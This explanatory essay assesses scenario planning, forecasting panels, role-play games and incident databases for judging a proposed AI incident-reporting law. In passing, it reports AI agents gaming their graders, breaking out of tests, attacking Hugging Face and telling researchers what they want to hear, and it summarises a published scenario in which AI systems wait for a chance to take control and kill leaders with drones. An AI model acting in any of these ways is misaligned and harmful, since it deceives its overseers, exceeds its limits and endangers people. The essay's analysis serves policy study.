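Historians disagree about whether this changed Shell's strategy. Bretton Fosbrook doubts it, but Turnbull thinks Wack's papers show that it did. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Jefferson traces one costly decision to earlier scenario work. Shell's planners had expected high oil prices to favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor company. It gave up its share in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit.

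Shell also used scenarios to persuade people outside the company. Andersson argues that it used them to promote a future in which multinational oil companies still played a leading part. Turnbull finds that when Shell warned the British government of a crisis and urged it to save energy, the company was partly trying to discourage nationalisation. A warning can be correct and still serve the people who give it, so it helps to check who wrote a set of AI scenarios and which policy looks best in the most optimistic one.

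### The steps

Shell's kind of scenario planning has never really been about predicting the future, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). In a video on Shell's website, Philip Bobbitt goes further and calls it a temptation to think that the method is about the future at all, because it is about how people make decisions now. Planners therefore start with a decision. Suppose a government is considering a law that would make AI companies report serious incidents, such as an AI that breaks out of a test or contributes to a death. The planners would work roughly as follows:

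1. Name the decision and a date. Should companies have to tell a regulator about serious incidents within 72 hours, and how well would such a law work in 2032?
2. List the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the answer. These include technical progress, investment, rivalry between countries, public opinion and the spread of models that anyone can download.
3. Separate the near-certain from the uncertain. People have already downloaded many capable models, and no government can call them back, so this belongs in every future. Nobody knows whether AI will keep improving quickly.
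4. Choose two uncertainties as axes. Both should matter to the decision, and neither should settle the other. Progress and investment would be a poor pair, because fast progress attracts money and slow progress drives it away, which would make two of the four futures hard to believe.
5. Write a short story for each future and give it a memorable name. Wack later thought his 1972 set was clumsy because it had six scenarios and none of them had a proper name.
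6. Test each option in each future. A good option works tolerably well in all of them, or is easy to change later.
7. Choose signs to watch, preferably ones that people can measure, to find out which future is getting closer.

### Four futures for AI

For the reporting law, one axis could be whether AI progress stalls or continues, and the other whether the most capable systems are in few hands or many. This gives four futures:

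- **Utility** (progress stalls, few hands). Three companies sell AI much as power companies sell electricity. It is useful but often wrong, and customers who have built their work around one supplier find it hard to leave.
- **Toolbox** (progress stalls, many hands). Cheap models run on every phone and laptop. Small firms and hospitals adapt them to their needs, and so do fraudsters. Some companies that borrowed to build huge data centres go bankrupt.
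- **Fortress** (progress continues, few hands). Two companies and a government agency run systems far beyond anything the public can use. Outsiders know only what the owners tell them.
- **Flood** (progress continues, many hands). Anyone can download an AI that does the work of a team of experts. Inventions multiply, but so do cyberattacks, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous model.

The Terminator and the Borg belong in Fortress, since Skynet is a single military system and the Borg share a single network. Economic collapse could happen in Fortress or Flood, because if AI keeps improving, firms can replace workers with it no matter who supplies it. None of the three stories fits Utility or Toolbox, so they leave out half of the grid. In those scenarios, mediocre AI can do damage when people rely on it too much, and a financial crisis could follow if AI disappoints its investors.

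Of the three stories, Flood includes only economic collapse, although misuse would probably be at its worst there. Even Fortress allows for many bad outcomes that the stories leave out. For example, its owners might use obedient machines to stay in power, without any uprising or hive mind.

The four futures need not be equally likely. A planner might give Fortress a 50 percent chance and Utility 5 percent. An empty part of the grid shows what the famous stories leave out, but a government shouldn't necessarily spend a quarter of its budget preparing for that future.

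### Testing one policy in all four

| Future | What a reporting law could do | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Reveal faults that affect many customers of the same company | It might burden new competitors more than the three giants |
| Toolbox | Reveal common errors and new kinds of fraud | Developers often don't know how people use a model they have downloaded |
| Fortress | Give outsiders a rare view of what is going wrong inside | Owners could hide incidents, and the government might exempt its own agency |
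| Flood | Let victims of a new attack warn others | Attackers would not report themselves, and a warning could not recall the model |

A law that applied only to developers of released products would work well in the Utility scenario but badly in the others. In Fortress, the most dangerous incidents could happen inside a company before any release. For instance, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents caused an outage during internal tests, and the company approved a restart three days later. If a 72-hour reporting rule had covered internal tests and counted the outage as an incident, a regulator would have heard about it by the day of the restart. The regulator might still have missed the danger, since OpenAI knew more and missed it too.

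In Toolbox and Flood, the law would also have to cover organisations that use AI or suffer attacks from it, such as hospitals and banks. With both changes, it would be of some use in all four futures, which is a good reason to pass it without first settling how fast AI will improve. A short form for small organisations would keep the cost down. The law would still not be enough in the two harder futures. In Fortress, a regulator would need the power to inspect companies, because their owners would have a strong incentive to hide accidents. In Flood, reports would be of little use without better defences against the attacks they described.

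This grid resembles Wack's French one because everybody already knows that progress and control are uncertain. The most useful step is to ask what people in each future would want, as Wack's team did with the oil producers.

The government could track two signs, the length of the tasks AI can complete and how many months the best downloadable models lag behind the best private ones. If tasks kept getting longer while the lag shrank towards zero, the world would be moving towards Flood, and spending on cyber defence should rise. If the lag grew to several years, inspections would matter more.

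### Combining more than two uncertainties

Two axes capture only two uncertainties, so they leave out a great deal. Morphological analysis handles more by listing a few possible values for each uncertainty and considering every combination.

| Factor | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress from now on | Stalls | Continues steadily | Accelerates |
| Who has the best systems | A few companies | One or two governments | Anyone |
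| Office work that AI does | Little | About half | Nearly all |
| The United States and China | A treaty that inspectors enforce | Rivalry | War |

Four factors with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. That is far too many to write up, so planners look for pairs of values that cannot go together. For example, AI that stalls at its present level could not do nearly all office work. Because the other two factors can each take any of three values, that pair appears in 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and ruling it out leaves 72.

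Suppose the planners also decide that inspectors could not enforce a treaty in a world where anyone can have the best systems. That pair also appears in nine futures, but one of them was already ruled out because it contains the first impossible pair too. The two decisions therefore remove 17 futures and leave 64. From these, the planners pick a handful that differ from each other as much as possible.

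The counting is exact, but it depends on judgements about what is impossible, and each mistake removes several futures at once. Jefferson describes a Shell report from January 1971 whose writers apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. A team that shared this view would have crossed out every combination with oil at $10, including the one that happened. It is safest to rule out only pairs that contradict each other and keep those that merely seem unlikely. The treaty in the example is a doubtful case, since somebody might invent a way to monitor chips wherever they are.

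### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that took part in the survey of campaign messages, published *Advanced AI*, which sets out five detailed scenarios for policymakers (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The team says it used expert consultation, morphological analysis and a systematic search for the factors that matter. It then charted the scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is, and describes their positions as approximate. These axes are nearly the same as those in the grid above, but the team used them to compare finished scenarios.

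Each of the five scenarios begins in mid-2025 and splits into two endings. In Plateau, the slowest, companies run short of good training data, AI agents get lost in long tasks, and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, gambles on one last enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and ordinary tool. In the other the run succeeds, but a rival soon offers a similar model for anyone to download, and people remove its safeguards and use it for a wave of cyberattacks.

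Take-off is the fastest scenario. AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them, and by summer 2028 they have almost taken it over. By 2030 they run whole organisations while humans approve their recommendations. In the happier of the two endings, people live in abundance and AI systems regularly consult them, though the systems no longer act only in human interests. In the other, the systems have been waiting for a chance to take control, and in 2032 they seize it by killing dozens of leaders with small drones.

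The remaining scenarios are mainly about who has power. In Big AI, a few American companies sell agents that everyone depends on, and in one ending not even governments can challenge those companies. In Arms race, the United States combines the work of its three leading AI companies in a secret project, and China concentrates its own efforts. The race leads either to a war over Taiwan, with automated systems launching strikes in seconds, or to a nuclear standoff and a fragile truce.

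The drones in Take-off are the closest thing to the Terminator, but even this ending differs from the film. Many AIs with conflicting goals negotiate and build a common successor, which keeps some humans alive in comfortable reserves. Economic collapse hardly appears in Take-off. Unemployment rises sharply in many countries in 2029 and the stock market crashes, yet production booms. The scenario also has "hiveminds", but they consist only of AI agents.

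These stories test the reporting law harder than the small grid does, because they contain events that the law's supporters might not have thought of. In Take-off, FrontierAI stops releasing its newest model and uses it only for its own research, without the usual safeguards. When it later gives the public an AI that it calls generally intelligent, that model is five months out of date. A law that covered only released products would miss the system that mattered most. In the bad ending of Plateau, the company whose safeguards fail urgently warns the world, but few people take the warning seriously. The law would therefore need to specify who must act on a report.

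### What the scenarios can and cannot support

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the online version of the study, draws five lessons for policymakers:

- AI may speed up its own development beyond what people can oversee.
- A future without major disruption is unlikely.
- Current methods of keeping models safe may fail as models become more capable.
- Power may concentrate among those who control models, chips and data centres, which is a particular danger for the European Union.
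- Societies need stronger defences if they want to keep the benefits of openly available models.

The last of these has the best support from the scenarios. Serious cyberattacks occur in Plateau, Arms race and Take-off, which otherwise have little in common, so better cyber defence would help in very different futures. The same reasoning favours the reporting law. However, the same team wrote all the scenarios, so the recurring attacks reflect that team's expectations and are not independent pieces of evidence.

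The scenarios cannot show that a future without disruption is unlikely. The team chose them partly to provoke thought, so they can't be used to estimate how likely such a future is. It may well be unlikely, but the evidence for that has to come from what existing AI can already do. The happier ending of Plateau, in which people come to see AI as just another tool, is also fairly close to a future without disruption.

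The Centre's scenarios are also not independent of *AI 2027*, the single detailed story from the AI Futures Project. Two of that story's writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gave advice or comments on the scenarios, which is part of the reason both works describe AI that takes over its own development. The Centre notes that its advisers do not necessarily endorse the result.

Another weakness of written scenarios is that the writers decide how everybody reacts. In Arms race, China's president acts against Taiwan because the writers needed a crisis. Avin (2024) surveys ways to think about the future of AI in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, and considers workshops, scenarios and role-play perhaps the most promising. In a role-play, people take the parts of governments or companies and respond to each other's moves, so they can surprise the organisers. Avin's survey led to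 a game about AI called *Intelligence Rising*. However, a single session of a game shows only what one group of players did.

Avin also complains that people focus on the extremes of paradise and disaster, a habit the biologist Drew Endy calls "the half pipe of doom", when the possibilities in between deserve much more attention. Plateau and Big AI fall in between, so they are useful even to someone who thinks neither will happen.

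### Have events favoured any of the scenarios?

By October 2026, events had diverged from the early chapters of Plateau. In that scenario, funding for giant data centres becomes harder to find by early 2026, and investment becomes scarce later in the year. But the leading companies' actual revenues and valuations kept rising in 2026. Agents in Plateau also keep failing at long tasks, while the best real models can now complete tasks too long for METR's tests to measure reliably.

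AI could still stall in 2027 or later, but at a much higher level than in the Plateau scenario and with more money at stake. Planners who want a slow scenario should therefore rewrite Plateau instead of dropping it.

In Plateau, AI agents often learn by 2026 to trick the software that grades them. This detail has held up very well, since OpenAI's agents were trying to do something close to it when they attacked Hugging Face. But it is little help in judging which scenario is coming true, because a useful sign has to differ between scenarios, and agents can cheat on tests whether progress is fast or slow. In Take-off, too, agents start telling researchers what they want to hear at about the same time.

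The evidence of capable agents also fits both Big AI and Take-off, since such agents are in wide use by 2026 in each. The two scenarios separate later. AI still needs human supervision in Big AI, while in Take-off it takes over nearly all of the research at the leading companies in the summer of 2028. An earlier sign would be a company keeping its best model for its own research, as FrontierAI does in 2027, but outsiders would learn of it only if the company told them or had to report it.

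## Does scenario planning improve judgement, and what else could?

Companies and governments have used scenario planning for more than half a century, but few researchers have tested it. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues looked for earlier experiments on managers' judgement and found three, all with students. They also found a study of real firms in which those that used scenarios grew faster and earned more, though this may be because successful firms have more time and money for such exercises. Paul Schoemaker, who wrote the most cited papers on the method, has called the evidence for it "anecdotal".

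### Experiments with students

In experiments Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after working with scenarios. The width of a range, such as 8 to 12 percent for a company's profit margin, shows how sure the student is. Wider ranges are an improvement if the earlier ones were too narrow, as people's ranges often are. But the experiments had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt even without the scenarios.

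Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group in 1996 and found the opposite. They asked psychology students to forecast figures such as world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than students who had read none. Schoemaker's students chose their own topics and knew them better, which may explain part of the difference.

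The third experiment concerned framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 20 percent chance of failure instead of an 80 percent chance of success. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated that quality themselves.

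In a later experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, people played a business game in which their old strategy stopped working. Those who analysed several scenarios were more likely to switch, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Players had to change strategy to succeed, so the experiment can't show whether scenarios help people tell a failing strategy from a good one that has produced a bad year.

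### Experiments with experts

Phadnis and colleagues held three one-day workshops with experts who plan or use American freight transport, including company executives and government officials. Each expert studied one of several futures in a small group, then heard from the groups that had studied the others. The experts judged possible investments, such as roads and rail lines, before and after this exercise.

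At a workshop for an ocean port, the experts changed 69.5 percent of their judgements, but their average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certain. The scenarios made some judgements firmer and others weaker. At another workshop, for a federal agency, the experts chose between fixed projects and more flexible ways to spend the money. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent.

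Scenario planners hope participants will come to prefer flexibility. But these workshops had no control group either, and people who have just spent a day hearing about different futures may guess which answer the organisers want.

The port experts also answered the questions after studying only their own scenario. When they changed their judgement of an investment that suited that scenario, they became more favourable 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for all investments. Reading a single scenario can therefore make experts favour the plans that suit it, which is a good reason to read *AI 2027* alongside other scenarios.

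Reading an opposing story does not reliably fix this. *Forecasting* (2020), a wide-ranging review, reports that people who read one became more confident in their original predictions. It concludes that scenarios make forecasts more accurate only in some circumstances.

### How the chances can add up to 158 percent

The best-known evidence against scenario exercises comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked political experts to work through many scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became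 less accurate.

The likely cause is that people explore one scenario at a time. An expert pictures Quebec leaving Canada and Alberta moving closer to the United States, and the details make this scenario more convincing, as in the conjunction fallacy. The expert raises its probability without lowering the others because, as Tetlock puts it, it "becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The expert then does the same with the next scenario.

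The table shows how this could affect a planner who considers four futures for AI. Progress stalls in Utility and Toolbox and continues in Fortress and Flood. All the numbers except the total of 158 are invented.

| Future | Before the exercise | After the exercise | Forced to add up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| Toolbox | 15% | 30% | 19% |
| Fortress | 50% | 60% | 38% |
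| Flood | 30% | 48% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Dividing every figure by 1.58 makes them add up to 100% but does not restore the original judgement. The planner now rates Utility more than twice as likely as before, and Fortress 12 percentage points less likely. The new figures may be better if the planner learned a good reason why AI might stall, but if Utility only became easier to picture, the correction hides the mistake by making the figures look consistent.

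It is safer to start from the total probability and divide it among the futures. The planner might first give a 20 percent chance that progress stalls, then decide that Toolbox accounts for three quarters of that, or 15 percent. To raise the probability of Utility after that, the planner has to choose which other future to make less likely.

### Who benefits from the exercise?

Schoemaker and Tetlock may have observed the same effect. Schoemaker thinks scenarios work by using one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, overconfidence. If so, the method works by making remote possibilities feel more likely. That would improve the judgement of people who had ignored those possibilities and worsen the judgement of people who already took them seriously.

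The people who most need the exercise may respond to it least. Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better. Foxes who specialised in the subject of the scenarios made the worst errors, while hedgehogs scoffed at the stranger scenarios and so avoided the mistake. In the port workshop, too, experts who were already certain changed only 37 percent of their judgements after studying one scenario, compared with 71 percent for the whole group, partly because they could not become more certain.

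Training can produce a better result. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, and warned them against giving outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence.

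The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table averages the published scores for people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts and people who worked in teams.

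| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training helped mainly in the first week, when people had little news to go on. Thinking of more possibilities may be most useful at that stage. Probability training helped throughout. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that a later version of the probability training, which took less than an hour, improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments.

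This is much better evidence than the workshops provide, because the assignment was random and the researchers checked the forecasts against real events. It shows that imagining more futures doesn't have to make people less accurate. The warning about totals may be why these volunteers did better than Tetlock's experts, but the two groups differed in many other ways. The questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, while scenario planners usually look years ahead.

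### The weaknesses that remain

Even a team that handles probabilities well can choose the wrong futures. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a workshop usually produces three to five scenarios, often from just two uncertainties, and tunnel vision draws people towards the futures that feel most familiar. A team that chose "AI obeys or rebels" and "people keep or lose their jobs" as its two uncertainties would produce the Terminator and economic collapse again.

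*Polyscene* describes a program that tries to avoid this by working through every sequence of events that its rules allow, up to a fixed length. In one test, it started with the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021. It found paths to war for five of the 15 pairs of countries, including all three pairs that went to war by 2026.

Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2 percent of the time. But anyone who follows the news would also pick hostile pairs, so the fair comparison is with an informed person's list. The researchers published the program in October 2026, after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced its rules. In a second test, on the Suez Canal, the program found the 2021 blockage but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. A program can search more combinations than a workshop can, but people still decide which events it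 may consider.

Readers can misuse a good set of scenarios too. Given a slow, a medium and a fast future, many people will treat the medium one as the forecast, even if the writers thought it unlikely. An even number of scenarios leaves no obvious middle one, and giving each a probability would help more.

Finally, few organisations publish their scenarios and then check how the resulting decisions turned out. A good decision can turn out badly by chance, so one case proves little, but without records nobody can learn from many cases.

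### Forecasting panels

Forecasters supply the probabilities that stories usually lack. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In its spring survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, the AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens this century, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

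These figures imply a roughly 40 percent chance of such an AI by 2050 (about half of 80 percent), because the 2050 date applies only if it arrives before 2100. People could easily misquote them as evidence that experts expect such an AI by 2050.

The panel also seems too cautious. FRI says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. FRI could check this only because the experts gave numbers that it could compare with events. The results are a reason to take earlier dates more seriously, but they don't show how much earlier, since an AI can do well on a benchmark long before it can do every office job.

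Long-range forecasts are harder to trust. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that accuracy declined faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even in the short term. So a useful check before relying on AI experts' views about 2050 is whether they beat other people on questions about next year.

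Brier scores also barely distinguish between forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1 percent chance this year and another gives it 1 percent. If it does not happen, their scores are 0.000002 and 0.0002, both almost perfect, although the second forecaster thought the disaster ten times as likely. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction to believe.

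A panel also answers only the questions it is given. Before July 2026, nobody could have asked how likely hundreds of AI agents were to attack a company together without first imagining such an attack.

### Role-play

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* between 2020 and 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In the game, two teams playing governments and two playing technology companies race to build advanced AI. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policies and divides up its research effort. A facilitator then determines the outcome, sometimes with dice.

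Some things happened again and again:

- Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it internally.
- Teams stole each other's AI models or research secrets in nearly every game.
- Governments that were losing the race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
- Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

The companies' behaviour is another reason to give a regulator inspectors as well as a reporting law.

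In about a third of the most recent games, the players in charge of China invaded Taiwan, largely to get its chip factories, but how often something happens in the games does not show how likely it is in reality. The same three people designed the game, ran it, compared notes and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitator's judgement also affected the outcome of nearly every policy, so the 43 games are not independent tests.

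The players were also unusual. Many already worked on AI or were training to, and most of the games took place in Britain and the United States or online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players who took the part of China made safety a priority. Since most players were American or European, this shows how some Westerners imagine the Chinese government. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one.

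In 2019 the designers set a faster pace of AI progress than they expected, to surprise the players. The faster pace turned out to be more accurate than their estimates. This shows the value of rehearsing a future in which AI advances faster than the organisers think likely, though one success is no reason to prefer games to forecasts.

### Incident databases

Stories supply vivid examples, but a regulator also needs to know how often things go wrong. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, and most reports are news articles. Editors decide which reports to accept, and they group those about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

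Both therefore depend heavily on what journalists learn and choose to cover. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably be included, while a hiring program that rejects good candidates may not be, because the candidates never find out about the mistake. Failures inside a company are left out unless somebody makes them public.

A rising count can mislead for the same reason. In this invented example, the number of entries grows fivefold while the technology becomes safer to use:

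| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of an AI system | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harmful errors | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that reaches the news | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 |
| Entries in the database | 20 | 100 |
| Harmful errors per million uses | 100 | 50 |

The third row matters in practice because Ryazanov and colleagues found far more news about AI after ChatGPT's release, which could have increased the count even if AI caused no more harm than before.

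Researchers can't calculate a rate from a list of incidents without knowing how often people use the system and how many errors go unreported. Compulsory reporting would help reveal unreported errors, and companies could supply the usage figures. Until then, the databases are better at showing what kinds of failure occur than how common they are.

Incident records are also little help in estimating the risk of disasters that have never happened. If a system has run 1,000 times without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as 0.3 percent per run, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance of seeing no disaster in 1,000 runs. For something that could kill millions of people, 0.3 percent is far too high. Records of smaller failures, such as agents that break out of tests, are more useful because they can provide early warning of a larger one.

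### Choosing a method

Avin concludes that no single tool is best, and that people who study the future of AI should use a more balanced mix. For the incident-reporting law, scenarios could help identify which failures the law should cover, and a role-play could reveal how companies might avoid it. Forecasters could then estimate how much the law would reduce a particular harm, and the incident reports would later help to check those estimates.

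| Decision | Most suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which situations should a law or emergency plan cover? | Scenario planning | Vivid futures may seem too likely |
| How much should a government spend on preventing a particular outcome? | Forecasting | Small probabilities and distant dates are hard to check |
| How might rivals respond to a treaty or a crisis? | Role-play | Players may misjudge the people they represent |
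| Which faults in existing systems need fixing first? | Incident reporting | Hidden failures and usage figures may be missing |
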